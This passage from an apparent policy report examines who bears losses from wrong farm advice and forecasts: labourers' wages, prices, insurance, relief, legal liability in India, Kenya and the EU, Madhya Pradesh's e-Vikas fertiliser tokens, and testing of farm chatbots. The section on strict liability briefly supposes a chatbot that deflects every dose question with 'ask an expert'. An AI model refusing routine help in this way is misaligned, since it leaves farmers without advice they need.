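5. The rain comes or fails, and farmers hire for the harvest from the same people.

If H(w\*) is the share of labourers whose outside offer is below the cut-off w\*, then H(w\*) is also the number of workers available, in both planting and harvest. At harvest, the wage has to satisfy

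H(w\*) = workers that farmers want at that wage

When the rain fails, there is little to harvest and farmers want few workers at any wage. A forecast of good rain has also made H(w\*) larger, so the wage has to fall further than it would after equally bad rain without the forecast.

Some labourers do use the forecast and stay because of it. Others would have stayed anyway, and they lose through no decision of their own because they now compete with more people for less work. Farmers recover part of their own loss by paying less for harvest labour, which shifts some of the cost from employers to workers.

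### The evidence from Indian districts

Rosenzweig and Udry tested the model in two ways. They first looked at who left six Indian villages in July and early August, just after the official forecast. About 16% of men aged 15 to 39 left. When the forecast was one standard deviation more optimistic (about 2.4% of normal rainfall), that share fell by 1.1 percentage points. Women rarely left, and the forecast made no difference to whether they did.

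They then compared men's daily wages between 2005 and 2010, using 106 districts for planting and 95 for the harvest. A forecast one standard deviation higher (about four points) lowered planting wages by about 2%. This fits the model, though one extra man staying for every 90 or so seems a small change to cause that drop.

The harvest result is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. In years of below-average rain, a more optimistic forecast went with lower harvest wages than in other years. The difference is statistically significant but comes to less than half a percent for a forecast four points higher. The published results also list no separate term for bad rain. If the researchers left it out, their estimate would mostly pick up the ordinary fall in wages after poor rain. The size of the estimate fits this explanation. Forecasts averaged about 95% of normal rainfall, and multiplying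 the estimate by 95 gives harvest wages about 10% lower in any bad year, whatever the forecast was.

The rainfall data were also poor. They came from only 81 weather stations, which were on average 82 miles from the district, and "bad rain" meant any rainfall below the long-run average.

Rosenzweig and Udry (2019) returned to the question in *Assessing the Benefits of Long-Run Weather Forecasting for the Rural Poor* with better data, including daily rainfall in each village and the wages of individual men from 2010 to 2014. Harvest wages moved more with the rain after a good forecast than after a bad one, as the model predicts, which makes the direction of the effect fairly credible. The planting result was less consistent. A pessimistic forecast raised planting wages by 5.7% in the villages, but in a national survey it lowered them by 2.1% in areas where the forecasts were skilful.

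India's employment guarantee offered rural households public work at a set wage, which helped labourers in bad years. The government introduced it in some districts first and had extended it to all of them by 2010. According to the 2014 paper, it raised planting wages by about 10%. It also seemed to raise harvest wages by about 6%, and by a further 9% in years of poor rain, although both harvest estimates could be due to chance. In effect, taxpayers insured labourers against a loss that no company covered.

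The damage can also reach people who don't farm. Hindustan Times' *Weak monsoon, crop failures, force farmers to cut spending* (2026) describes shopkeepers losing trade as farmers cut spending after India's weakest monsoon in more than a decade. Shopkeepers would lose the same trade if bad advice, rather than weather, had caused the crop failures.

### Prices when everyone hears the same news

Uganda's Market Information Service collected crop prices in the main market towns and broadcast them on local FM radio. In *Getting Prices Right*, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott (2009) compared households with and without a radio and found evidence that better-informed farmers bargained for higher prices. In a 2012 follow-up, they accounted for the broadcasts' effects on the whole market and concluded that farmers' average revenue had barely changed.

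Both findings can be true. If informed farmers get a better deal and sell more as a result, the extra grain lowers the price for everybody else. Farmers without a radio earn less because of the broadcasts. This also makes them a misleading comparison group, because their losses widen the gap between them and the informed farmers even if farmers as a whole gain nothing.

The same problem affects any programme that works well for a few farmers. *Scaling Agricultural Policy Interventions* used a model of Ugandan farming and trade to study a subsidy for modern inputs. The subsidy's average effect and the way its gains were divided differed meaningfully between a local programme and a large one.

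Advice to plant a particular crop can be right for each farmer but reduce growers' total income from that crop when many follow it. Suppose, to make the sums easy, that buyers will take 10% more green gram only if the price falls by 20%, and that an adviser persuades enough farmers to switch to raise the harvest by 10%. Growers now sell 110 bags for every 100 they sold before, at 80% of the old price, so their total income from the crop falls by 12%. Growers who never heard the advice lose 20% of their income from the crop because they sell the same amount at the lower price, while buyers gain.

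How far the price falls depends on how well traders can move the crop. If they can take it to other regions, extra supply from one district will hardly change the price. When advice reaches the whole country, they have fewer places to send the extra crop. In July 2026 the Indian government called on farmers nationwide to switch to faster-maturing crops, but there seems to be no published evidence of how this affected prices. In a dry year, poor yields may have kept the harvest small enough for prices to hold up.

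When many farmers make the same mistake and the harvest falls, prices rise. Farmers who still have something to sell get more for it, which makes up part of their loss. Labourers have no crop to sell and buy most of their food, so they could face lower wages and higher grain prices in the same season.

### Lenders

A lender can share a farmer's loss by delaying repayment or cancelling part of the debt. In Maharashtra this usually requires an official drought declaration. According to Article 14's *Promises To Farmers Dry Up, As Maharashtra Enters Another Season Of Drought*, after a declaration banks restructure crop loans and pause collection, farmers get a third off the electricity bill for their pumps, and the employment guarantee covers more kinds of work.

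Restructuring gives the farmer time, but she still owes the money. Gotekar's debt had been restructured once, and then he lost his next loan as well. Restructuring also doesn't cover debts to private lenders, which made up 500,000 of Kakade's 800,000 rupees. And if a farmer loses her crop to a wrong dose in a year of good rain, there will be no drought declaration to make her eligible.

Lenders can increase the harm from wrong advice by acting on it too, as banks may have done in Zimbabwe in 1997. A lender that relied on an adviser's forecast to approve a loan would have good reason to share the loss if the forecast was wrong, but loan contracts don't normally require this.

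### Why rainfall insurance does not cover bad advice

Index insurance, which some farmers in the Telangana trial could get, pays on a weather measurement alone. A simple contract might be

payment = 50 rupees × (200 − rainfall in mm), or nothing if at least 200 mm falls

If 140 mm falls, every policyholder gets 3,000 rupees. The insurer saves the cost of inspections, and farmers can't increase the payment by neglecting their crops. The disadvantage is that the payment may not match the loss, a problem that insurers call basis risk. Losses from bad advice fall almost entirely into that gap:

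| What happened | Farmer's loss | What the insurance pays |
|---|---|---|
| The rain failed | Her crop | The agreed amount |
| The rain failed after a forecast of good rain | Her crop, plus the extra she spent because of the forecast | The same amount |
| Normal rain, but a wrong dose, variety or sowing date | Part or all of her crop | Nothing |
| Normal rain after a false drought warning | The harvest from land she left empty | Nothing |

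Latur shows how far an insurance payout can fall short of a farmer's loss, even when the weather caused the loss. By 20 July, Marathwada had received 253.3 mm of rain since the start of June, against a normal 250.6 mm. A contract based on total rainfall would have paid nothing, although three weeks without proper rain had damaged the crops. A contract based on consecutive dry days could have paid. Insurers can improve an index in this way to cover false starts to the monsoon, but no measure of rainfall will detect a wrong pesticide dose.

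Insurance based on the average harvest in an area would do better. If an adviser gives a whole district the same bad advice, the average harvest falls and every policyholder is paid. A single farmer misled by a chatbot would get nothing, because one bad field hardly changes the average. The insurance therefore covers the widespread mistakes that strain neighbours and lenders most.

Rosenzweig and Udry (2014) point out that even perfect rainfall insurance would leave labourers exposed to the extra fall in wages that follows a mistaken forecast. They call this "a missing market for forecast insurance". A policy could pay out when the official forecast was above some level and the measured rain was far below it. Both numbers are public, so nobody would have to prove who had relied on the forecast. The policy would cover only forecasts and, like other index insurance, would need a subsidy. Rosenzweig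 and Udry (2019) note that the costs of marketing, payments and weather stations make unsubsidised index insurance too expensive for most rural people.

### Government relief

Governments compensate farmers for damaged crops without asking whether advice contributed. The payments are usually small. Maharashtra pays 8,500 rupees a hectare, for up to two hectares, when rain damages rain-fed crops, according to Mongabay India's *intense rains inundate farms in region known for droughts* (2025). That is about 3,400 rupees an acre, or 14% of the roughly 25,000 rupees an acre that one farmer there said it cost to grow soybean. The state raised the rate to 13,600 rupees a hectare and the limit to three hectares in January 2024, then restored the old terms in May 2025.

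After a drought in 2026, Kenya's government tried to help farmers replant by halving the price of certified maize seed and cutting the price of a bag of subsidised fertiliser from 2,500 to 2,000 shillings, as Nation's *Drought-hit farmers wary of replanting* (2026) reports. A farmer who bought one bag of fertiliser and ten kilograms of seed would save 2,000 shillings. Many farmers still hesitated to replant. Some were repaying loans for the crop they had just lost, and the subsidy didn't cover fuel, herbicide or labour. Only farmers on the government's digital register could get it.

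This kind of relief spreads the loss across taxpayers, which makes sense when the adviser is a public service that taxpayers also benefit from. But the money doesn't come out of the adviser's budget, so the relief gives the adviser no reason to be more careful.

### Why advisers do not guarantee their advice

None of the large services, including the monsoon texts, FarmerChat and Bharat-VISTAAR, is known to compensate farmers for mistakes. The nearest case is a compensation scheme in eastern Maharashtra, described in Kulkarni's *Bollworms, genetic revolution failure sting Vidarbha's cotton farmers*, that included payments from seed companies whose cotton did not resist pests as they had claimed it would. The authorities barely enforced those payments, even though it is much easier to hold a company to a specific claim about a product it sold than to general advice.

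A rough calculation shows why an adviser would hesitate. Suppose a forecast service promises 5,000 rupees to each farmer whom a badly wrong text misleads, and that such an error happens one season in twenty. If the texts change what 2% of recipients do, the average cost per recipient is

0.02 × 5,000 / 20 = 5 rupees a season

That is about twice the cost of sending the forecasts, and still cheap. But the operator can't tell these farmers from the ones who would have sown that week anyway. If 40% of recipients sowed and all of them claimed, the cost would be

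0.40 × 5,000 / 20 = 100 rupees a season

This is more than forty times the cost of the forecasts. The claims would also arrive together, so the service, with 38.8 million recipients, would owe 78 billion rupees after one bad season.

A narrower promise would be more practical. A chatbot operator stores its conversations and can check whether an answer gave a dose far above the one on the label. If so, it could refund the pesticide and pay a fixed sum to a farmer who shows a receipt and a photograph of the damage. Nobody would have to work out why the season went badly. Such errors are probably rare enough for a service to afford the payments, and the operator would learn from claims about mistakes it now has little chance of discovering. Farmers owed more might still have a legal claim.

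### Farmers also pay when nobody advises them

An adviser could avoid all of these losses by saying nothing, but farmers would then pay for their own mistakes. Brahmaji (2026) reports in *Information gap results in crop loss, financial distress for farmers in Andhra* that farmers in Andhra Pradesh increasingly choose crops and inputs without scientific guidance and blame their losses on a lack of timely information. They may be overestimating how much advice would have helped, since it is easy to see after a bad season what they should have planted.

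In March 2017, heavy rain and hail destroyed winter crops on more than 80,000 hectares in Maharashtra, and farmers complained that the weather department had not warned them. A warning could have saved only the crops that were ready to cut. The department's text alerts reached about 7 million of the state's 13.4 million farmers, so nearly half would have missed a warning anyway.

Kim Taveras's findings also support giving farmers advice. False starts to the rains do extra damage because farmers lack the information to recognise them, and India's monsoon forecasts are meant to supply that information. Farmers who got Ama Krushi's calls in Odisha harvested about 4% more rice. Withholding a service like that hurts farmers every season, even when nobody notices.

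### Counting the gains and the losses

A randomised trial already includes the adviser's ordinary mistakes. If some farmers in the Odisha trial lost money because of a bad recommendation, their losses are part of the 4% average, and subtracting them again would count them twice. What a trial of two or three seasons can miss is a rare mistake that harms many people at once. The fair sum is therefore

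net gain = average gain in the trial − (chance of a rare shared mistake × the extra loss it causes)

The extra loss should exclude what farmers would have lost through their own mistakes in the same season.

Rosenzweig and Udry's 2019 paper offers figures for both sides in the case of the monsoon forecast. In villages where the forecast had some skill, a correct forecast raised farmers' profits by 11.5%, and a wrong one lowered them by the same amount. They estimate that a correct forecast would be worth 29.1 billion rupees to India's 118.7 million farmers. That is the gain in a year when the forecast is right. Averaging over good and bad years gives much less:

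| Forecast right | Average change in profit | Total for Indian farmers |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 55% | 1.2% | 2.9 billion rupees |
| 60% | 2.3% | 5.8 billion rupees |
| 75% | 5.8% | 14.6 billion rupees |
| 100% | 11.5% | 29.1 billion rupees |

Between 1999 and 2010, the official forecast for the whole country was right only slightly more than half the time, which would put it in one of the table's first rows. Farmers respond more strongly to a good forecast, but the table assumes they respond equally to any forecast, so it understates how fast the gains rise with accuracy. The total may also be too low, since it implies an average profit of only about 2,100 rupees per farmer.

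Labourers get almost none of this. The same paper estimates that they gain 61 million rupees from a correct forecast, or about 0.6 rupees for each of India's 105 million casual workers, compared with 245 rupees per farmer. The researchers call both figures lower bounds. The figure for labourers counts only the 2% or so who change their plans to migrate, and it leaves out any effect of the forecast on wages. It therefore omits what the other 98% could gain when the forecast is right or lose when it is wrong.

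Adding up rupees also counts each rupee the same, whoever gains or loses it. If a forecast earns 1,000 rupees for a landowner with savings and costs a labourer 900, the total is positive, but the labourer's family may go without food. Separate results for landowners and labourers would at least show that one group gained while the other lost.

Existing trials can't supply those results. The Telangana forecast trial, for example, included about five farmers in each village, far too few to affect local wages or crop prices. To measure those effects, researchers would have to send the advice to most farmers in randomly chosen districts and record wages and prices as well as harvests.

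## Who can be held responsible

A farmer who loses a crop because of a free chatbot's advice has little chance of winning compensation in court. India's consumer law leaves out most free services. The European Union's new product law covers free software but not the loss of crops grown only for sale. No court seems to have ruled on a farm chatbot's mistake yet, so much of this section draws on rulings about hospitals, seed companies, banks and newspapers.

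### Four meanings of responsibility

People who hold an adviser responsible for a loss can mean four different things:

- **Cause:** the loss would not have happened without the advice.
- **Blame:** the adviser took less care than it should have.
- **Legal liability:** a court can order the adviser to pay.
- **Duty to explain:** the adviser has to tell people what happened and why.

An adviser can be responsible in one of these ways and not in the others:

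| What happened | Cause | Blame | Liability | Duty to explain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A careful forecast of good rain failed, and a farmer lost the extra seed she had sown because of it | Yes, together with the weather | No | Almost never | Yes, for a public forecaster |
| A chatbot gave an outdated dose because nobody had updated its manuals | Yes | Yes | Depends on the country and on who paid | Yes |
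| A well-tested chatbot invented a dose | Yes | Perhaps not | Possible in the EU, where product liability does not require fault | Yes |
| An operator skipped its checks, but the farmer ignored the wrong answer | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The last column is partly a moral claim. Indian citizens can demand records from a public body under the Right to Information Act, but a private operator often has no similar legal duty to disclose its records.

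### What a farmer has to prove

In India, Kenya and other countries whose courts follow English common law, the usual claim would be negligence. The farmer has to prove that the adviser owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness caused her loss.

Free advice can create a duty of care. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), an advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's free reference for a client. Britain's highest court held that someone who gives advice knowing that another person will rely on it can owe that person a duty, even without a contract. The agency still lost the case, because the bank had given the reference "without responsibility". The operator of an advice service could try to protect itself with a similar disclaimer. A farmer would have a better argument against the operator if a chatbot had answered a question about her own field than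 if she had relied on a forecast sent to a whole state, because courts are reluctant to recognise a duty to an unlimited number of people.

Carelessness is harder to prove. Even a careful operator's system can give a wrong answer, so the farmer would have to show, for example, that the operator had loaded an old manual or skipped its tests. That evidence is on the operator's computers. If she asked by phone, she may not even be able to prove what the answer was.

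Several companies may also be involved. If the speech software mistranscribed a farmer's question, the translation software garbled it and the language model made up an answer, each supplier can blame another. A farmer suing for negligence has to show which supplier was careless.

Causation is a problem because crops also fail in bad weather. Civil courts generally ask whether the advice was more likely than not to have caused the loss. In these made-up examples, 100 farmers follow each piece of wrong advice:

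| Wrong advice | Would have lost the crop anyway | Lost it after following the advice | Chance that the advice caused a given loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting date slightly wrong | 20 | 30 | 10 / 30 = 33% |
| Planting date badly wrong | 20 | 45 | 25 / 45 = 56% |
| Pesticide dose ten times too high | 2 | 40 | 38 / 40 = 95% |

Without other evidence, all 30 farmers in the first row would lose in court, including the ten whose crops the advice ruined. All 45 in the second row could win, even the 20 whose crops would have failed anyway. A farmer can improve her chances with evidence about her own field, such as a neighbour's healthy crop sown a week later. She also has to show that she wouldn't have planted on that date without the advice.

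### India: free services and consumer law

India's Consumer Protection Act of 2019 lets people take complaints to special commissions, which are meant to be cheaper and simpler than ordinary courts, but the complainant has to be a consumer. For services, the Act defines a consumer as someone who pays or promises to pay (lawx.in, *Section 2 of The Consumer Protection Act, 2019*, 2019). The law firm Nishith Desai Associates concludes in *New Consumer Protection Law in India* (2019) that someone who uses a free service is not a consumer, though whether a service is really free depends on the facts of each case.

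In *Indian Medical Association v V.P. Shantha* (1995), India's Supreme Court held that consumer law did not apply to a hospital that treated everybody free. If a hospital charged some patients, however, those it treated free could also complain under it. Bharat-VISTAAR, the Indian government's farm adviser, looks like the hospital that treats everybody free, while a company that gives free advice alongside the seed it sells looks more like the one that charges some patients.

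The Act also protects people who benefit from a service that someone else has paid for. A farmer could therefore argue that a foundation or ministry had paid the operator on her behalf. The argument might work against a private contractor, but it is weak against the government because the court in the hospital case refused to treat taxes as payment for a service.

Farmers have a stronger claim when they have bought something. In *National Seeds Corporation v M. Madhusudhan Reddy* (2012), the Supreme Court let farmers bring consumer complaints over defective seed. The company objected that they had not sent samples to a laboratory, but the court accepted that a farmer sows the seed she buys and can't be expected to keep some for testing. A sympathetic court might reason the same way about a farmer who did not record a phone call.

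The Act's rules on harm caused by products could help a farmer who pays for advice. lawx.in's *Section 85 of The Consumer Protection Act, 2019* (2019) lists the grounds on which a "product service provider" is liable, including negligence, withholding information and failing to give adequate warnings. The provision seems to have been written for businesses such as repairers, and it isn't clear that giving advice about a product counts as servicing it. If it does, recommending a pesticide through a chatbot without mentioning gloves might count as a failure to give adequate warnings.

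Terms of use are another obstacle for a farmer seeking compensation. The disclaimer on the Digital India portal, a government website that does not give farm advice, is typical. Under it, visitors use the site at their "sole risk", and the agencies behind it accept no liability for any loss from using it, including loss caused by their own errors. If a farm service had similar terms, an app user might have to accept them on a screen, but a farmer who phones the service may never hear them, so the operator would find it harder to argue that she had agreed.

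### Kenya: a constitutional right

Farmers in Kenya use FarmerChat and several of the AIEP chatbots. Article 46 of the country's constitution entitles consumers to services of reasonable quality and to compensation for loss caused by defects in those services. It applies to public bodies as well as private companies and does not expressly require the consumer to have paid.

This gives a Kenyan farmer a better starting point than an Indian farmer. She would still have to persuade a court that a user of a free chatbot is a consumer and that a wrong answer is a defect in the service. She would also have to prove that the answer caused her loss, and the constitution does not make that easier.

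### The European Union: software is a product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) applies to products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. An injured person has to show that a product was defective, meaning less safe than the public is entitled to expect, and that the defect caused damage. They do not have to prove carelessness.

Several of its rules deal with the problems that a farmer would face in a negligence claim:

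- **Missing evidence:** if she makes a plausible case, a court can order the operator to disclose what it has. If the operator refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Causation:** once she proves the defect, the court presumes that it caused any damage of a kind typical of that defect. The operator can try to rebut this.
- **Several companies:** if more than one is liable, she can claim the full amount from any of them. An organisation that puts its own name on a product made by someone else counts as its manufacturer.
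- **Disclaimers:** terms of use cannot remove or limit her rights.
- **Price:** the rules cover products supplied free in the course of business, and in the preamble the European Union includes products made for publicly funded services.

But the directive covers only certain kinds of damage. It excludes damage to property "used exclusively for professional purposes", so a farmer who sells her whole crop could not claim for it. A family that eats part of its harvest has a better argument, because the preamble supports compensation for property with both private and professional uses. The preamble also excludes purely financial losses. A wrong dose that kills the crop damages property, but a late planting date that reduces the harvest probably damages nothing the farmer already owned. A farmer poisoned by a wrong dose could claim for her injuries and the income she lost as a result.

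It is also unclear whether a wrong answer counts as a defect in software. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, but it does not treat information as one. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that wrong advice in an Austrian newspaper did not make the newspaper a defective product. A column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction.

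An operator could argue that a chatbot quoting an outdated manual is like the newspaper. The argument is weaker if the manual was right and the software generated a different dose, because the error came from the way the software works. Even then, a judge could treat the chatbot's answer as information and reject the claim.

The directive covers only products supplied on the EU market, so it would not help the Embu bean farmer discussed earlier, even if a European company had built her chatbot.

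### The withdrawn AI directive and the AI Act

European farmers who grow only for sale must still rely mainly on contracts or national negligence law. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, its main provisions would have eased evidence requirements, let courts order AI providers to hand over evidence, and presumed causation in some cases. The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it did not expect governments to agree.

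Politicians disagreed over whether the proposal was needed. Parliament's internal market committee had called it premature and unnecessary, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*. IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025) reports that Henna Virkkunen, a vice-president of the Commission, argued it would have led to different rules in different countries. Axel Voss, the member of parliament in charge of the proposal, accused the Commission of a "Wild West approach", according to the law firm Wiggin. Farm advice supports Voss's position, because the new product liability rules give little help to growers who sell their whole crop.

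The EU's AI Act is mainly meant to prevent harm, not to compensate people for it. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, but not farm advice. An ordinary farm chatbot therefore does not have to meet the Act's strictest requirements for testing, records and human oversight, even if it recommends pesticide doses.

### The police complaint in Beed

In 2017, farmers in Beed, Maharashtra, accused India's weather office of colluding with seed and pesticide makers, and took their complaint to the police rather than a civil court. According to NDTV, one of them, Gangabhishan Thaware of Anandgaon village, said that officials had promised ample rain, and that farmers had sown because of this and lost hundreds of thousands of rupees.

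Colluding to rig the monsoon forecast would have been a crime, but getting it wrong was not. *Weatherman can't go to jail because the farmer complains* (Sharma, 2017) points out that dozens of scientists across the country prepare the forecast, and all of them would have had to take part. Rainfall in the wider region had been normal so far, as predicted, though it might not have rained in Thaware's village. No model could forecast a season's rain for a district, let alone a village.

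No charge or trial seems to have followed, but farmers elsewhere in the region made similar complaints. A year later, a farmers' leader in Parbhani wanted the police to charge the department's director with cheating, NDTV reports. DNA's *Maharashtra* describes a farmer in Latur district who made the same demand. Criminal law was poorly suited to most of what the farmers wanted, because cheating requires dishonesty and they would have had to show that officials knew the forecast was false.

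According to NDTV, Thaware also said that a delegation of farmers had met weather officials in Pune and asked the department to take responsibility for their losses. Parliament was a more suitable place to ask for an explanation, because a minister has to answer a written question without anyone proving fault, although the answer does not compensate farmers. In *Monsoon Forecast* (2017), a written question in the Lok Sabha, seven members asked the earth sciences minister whether the government knew that foreign agencies had predicted a weak monsoon and how it had reacted.

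### Why public forecasters are hard to sue

India's Disaster Management Act of 2005 protects officials from legal action over warnings of an impending disaster they issue as part of their work. This would probably cover a false drought warning. It is less clear that it covers a mistaken forecast of good rain, because that is not a warning.

American courts also protect forecasters. In *Brown v United States* (1986), the families of fishermen who had drowned in a storm off New England sued the government because the weather service had not repaired a broken buoy. They won at trial, but an appeals court overturned the judgment. It held that the agency's decisions about its forecasting equipment were policy choices for which the government could not be sued.

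Protecting forecasters from liability makes sense because if a weather office had to pay for every false alarm but not for storms it failed to mention, its staff would have a reason to stay silent. This argument applies much less to a pesticide dose, because an operator can check it against the label before a farmer sees it.

### When advice becomes an allocation: e-Vikas

In Madhya Pradesh, a state in central India, the government uses software to calculate how much fertiliser a farmer should buy and requires her to get a digital token before she can collect it. The e-Vikas system applies a fixed formula to state records of her land and crops. Under rules from April 2026, a token lasted three days and a farmer could get at most 50 bags a month, according to Free Press Journal's *MP Farmers To Receive Fertiliser Based On Land & Crop Requirements* (2026).

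The state's agriculture secretary, Nishant Warwade, said that the quantities were "purely advisory" and that farmers could apply again for as much as they needed. He told The Economic Times that 1.3 million farmers had used the system by early May and that fewer than 5% had asked for more, which he took as a sign that farmers accepted the recommendations. The interview, *e-Vikas is driving behavioural shift towards need-based fertiliser use among farmers*, came from a trip that his department had invited the reporter on.

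The 5% could also mean that applying again was too much trouble. *Digitisation rush* (Shagun, 2026) describes Ram Bharose Damle, a 70-year-old with one acre, who spent about two hours a day for five days at a village computer centre trying to get fertiliser. He said the website worked for perhaps half an hour a day. When he finally got through, it directed him to a collection point 35 to 40 km away for a single bag. A farmer who thinks he needs two bags may well settle for one rather than go through that again.

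A farmer can buy less fertiliser than the system recommends, but to buy more she has to apply again and hope that it arrives before the crop needs it. A recommendation that is too low for her soil is therefore worse for her than one that is too high, as Kenya's official package was.

It is less clear how she can appeal. Warwade described a process for farmers with missing or incorrect records, in which a local revenue official checks the application, usually within 24 hours. That would help a tenant missing from the land register, but it doesn't give a farmer an independent person who can decide that the formula is wrong for her field.

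Protests changed the system faster than individual complaints did. On 29 July 2026 the government suspended the tokens and set up a review committee, Free Press Journal's *MP Govt Raises Moong Procurement To 60% After Farmers’ Protest* (2026) reports. The Hitavada's *State’s procurement cap leaves farmers unimpressed despite relief on e-tokens* (2026) attributes the suspension to frequent server crashes. In August the chief minister, Mohan Yadav, said that farmers could buy the fertiliser they wanted, according to the newspaper Deshbandhu. The same month, a farmer in Alirajpur district said he had tried three times with tokens and got nothing in 17 days, Free Press Journal reports. By autumn the tokens were back, and farmers in Gwalior district booked 1,650 of them on 3 December, according to the newspaper Nai Dunia.

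Yadav also said in November that collectors, the officials who run each district, would be responsible if farmers had trouble getting fertiliser (Prokerala, 2026, *Madhya Pradesh CM directs collectors to ensure uninterrupted fertiliser supply to farmers*). This gives farmers someone to complain to, but collectors did not design the software and may be unable to fix it. In neighbouring Uttar Pradesh, a court had ruled in August that the equivalent official had no power under the national fertiliser rules to supervise distribution, and had ordered the supply of 100 tonnes of fertiliser (Upadhyay, 2026, *Allahabad High Court Says DM Has No Power To Supervise Fertilizer Distribution*).

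That order shows one way an allocation is easier to challenge than advice. A court can review a public decision and order officials to act, without the farmer having to prove how much her harvest suffered. The token system also records what she asked for and what she received. Some retailers had already challenged e-Vikas in the state's High Court, and the case was still undecided when Warwade spoke in May.

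The stakes are also higher when a system allocates a product than when it gives advice, because only some farmers follow advice but an allocation affects everyone who needs the product. In the EU, an allocation system like e-Vikas would be more likely than a chatbot to count as high-risk, because the AI Act's list includes systems that authorities use to decide who gets essential public benefits, though it is debatable whether subsidised fertiliser is such a benefit.

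### Should operators pay for their mistakes?

The main argument for making operators pay is that they can prevent mistakes more cheaply than farmers can. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi called such a party the "cheapest cost avoider". An operator can check a dose once for everyone who will ask about it, while each farmer would have to find a label or an agronomist.

Suppose that checking all pesticide answers costs an operator 2 million rupees a year and prevents 400 wrong doses, each of which would cost a farmer 10,000 rupees. The checks are worth doing because they prevent losses of 4 million, but the operator saves that money only if it has to compensate farmers for its mistakes.

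The EU's lawmakers take a similar view of products in general. In the directive's preamble they call liability without fault the "sole means" of sharing the risks of modern technology fairly.

One argument against holding free services liable is that they cannot pass the cost on. A shop can add the expected cost of claims to its prices, but a charity that charges nothing has to find the money elsewhere. Suppose a charity's advice is worth 50 million rupees a year to farmers but, even with good checks, causes losses of 1 million. If the charity has to pay the 1 million, plus lawyers and doubtful claims, and its donors won't cover the bill, it will close, and farmers will lose far more than they would have gained in compensation.

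Strict liability could also push operators that stay open towards saying less. The law usually holds an adviser liable for a wrong answer but not for an unhelpful one. A chatbot that answers every question about doses with "ask an expert" would rarely be liable, even though many farmers have no expert to ask.

There seems to be no good evidence on how many free farm services would close or cut back. EU lawmakers took part of the objection seriously. To avoid hampering innovation and research, they exempted free, open-source software supplied outside business, but not every free product.

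The argument against making operators compensate farmers is strongest for small charities and weakest for governments and large companies. A ministry that can pay for a national chatbot can also budget for compensating farmers harmed by its advice. The argument is also stronger for forecasts than for doses, because even the best forecaster will sometimes be wrong about the rain. A reasonable rule would make operators pay for errors that a check against an official source would have caught, even if the farmer can't prove carelessness, but not for careful forecasts that turn out to be wrong.

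Farmers would still have a reason to be careful, because the EU directive lets a court reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault, for example by ignoring a clear label. However, its preamble states that warnings alone can't make a defective product safe, so an operator could not avoid liability by telling every user to double-check.

Suppliers should share the cost of their errors. If the operator pays the farmer first and then recovers the money from the translation company, the farmer does not have to work out which program failed. The directive allows such claims between companies. But a small charity may have little power to negotiate with a large model developer, and could end up paying for mistakes it had no way to fix.

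### Compensation without a lawsuit

A compensation fund could pay farmers without asking a court to find anyone at fault. The closest precedent is for vaccines, which public agencies also recommend to very large numbers of people and which occasionally cause harm. After lawsuits led several American vaccine makers to leave the market in the 1980s, Congress created a no-fault programme in 1986. A tax on each dose, set at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine protects against, pays for compensation. Claimants don't have to prove carelessness, and for listed injuries that appear within a set time, the programme presumes that the vaccine was the cause.

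A farm-advice fund could similarly list errors, such as a dose more than twice the label amount, and presume that the advice caused any crop damage reported within two weeks. The farmer would have to prove what the advice was and that the crop was damaged, but not how the mistake happened. She could receive a fixed sum within weeks, in time to sow again.

The fund would be better at covering isolated errors than errors that affect many farmers at once. A levy of one rupee per recipient per season on a service the size of India's monsoon texts would raise 38.8 million rupees a season, enough for 7,760 payments of 5,000 rupees. If a bad text misled 2% of recipients, paying each of them 5,000 rupees would cost 3.9 billion rupees, or 100 seasons of the levy. Only a government or a large insurer could cover that.

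The EU directive allows countries to use compensation schemes when nobody liable can pay, preferably schemes that don't use public money. Public money may be hard to avoid for free farm advice, because there are no sales on which to charge a levy. Governments and donors would have to pay into the scheme as part of the cost of the service.

Under a flat levy, careless operators would also pay the same as careful ones. The fund could charge operators more if their answers led to more claims, as insurers do with drivers. But it would need to compare claims with the number of questions about doses each operator answered, or it would penalise the services that farmers use most for their riskiest decisions.

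## How to oversee an adviser that many people follow

Tests before release find common errors in farm advice, and a reviewer can correct a wrong dose before the farmer sees it, but rare and local mistakes often get past both. An operator therefore also needs a way to find and correct advice it has already sent. India's national services publicly document some safeguards, mainly the use of official sources, but the people who check these services mostly belong to the organisations that built or run them.

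| Safeguard | What it catches | What gets past it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests with expert questions | Common factual errors | Rare errors and errors about one place | Agronomists' time |
| Human review of answers | Wrong doses, unsuitable products | Errors that reviewers approve out of habit | Staff and delay |
| Release by lot | Advice that looks right but loses money | Rare errors | Some farmers wait for the service |
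| Monitoring and correction | Faults that appear after release | Advice that farmers have already followed | Record-keeping, perhaps some trust |
| Second sources | One supplier's errors | Errors that the sources share | Slower answers, more upkeep |

### Testing before release

Kpodo, Jagannath and colleagues, in *Beyond the model*, a post that CGIAR published in May 2026, describe three levels at which testers should assess a farm chatbot:

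- Model: whether the language model gets facts right and reasons well.
- System: whether farmers can use the service and find its answers useful.
- Process: who governs the service, how the operator handles risks, and what human experts do.

The idea came from a webinar in November 2025. The post gives its authors' own opinions and is not a CGIAR standard.

Tests of the model alone would miss some simple problems that can keep farmers from reaching accurate answers. In one Precision Development app, users often tapped the words beside the buttons for temperature, prices and language instead of the buttons, so they had trouble finding these functions.

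The process level is the vaguest. The post's example is Precision Development's (PxD's) own product test, which measures things like response time, uptime and error handling, according to PxD's *Evaluating AI for Learning*. An operator could pass that test without deciding who can switch the chatbot off or who will tell farmers about a wrong dose.

At the model level, Precision Development has experts check a set of questions and their correct answers. A language model then scores the chatbot's answers against this set, and an expert scores some of the same answers to test whether the automatic scores are reliable. The organisation calls any such set a "best-effort approximation", because farming knowledge differs between places and keeps changing.

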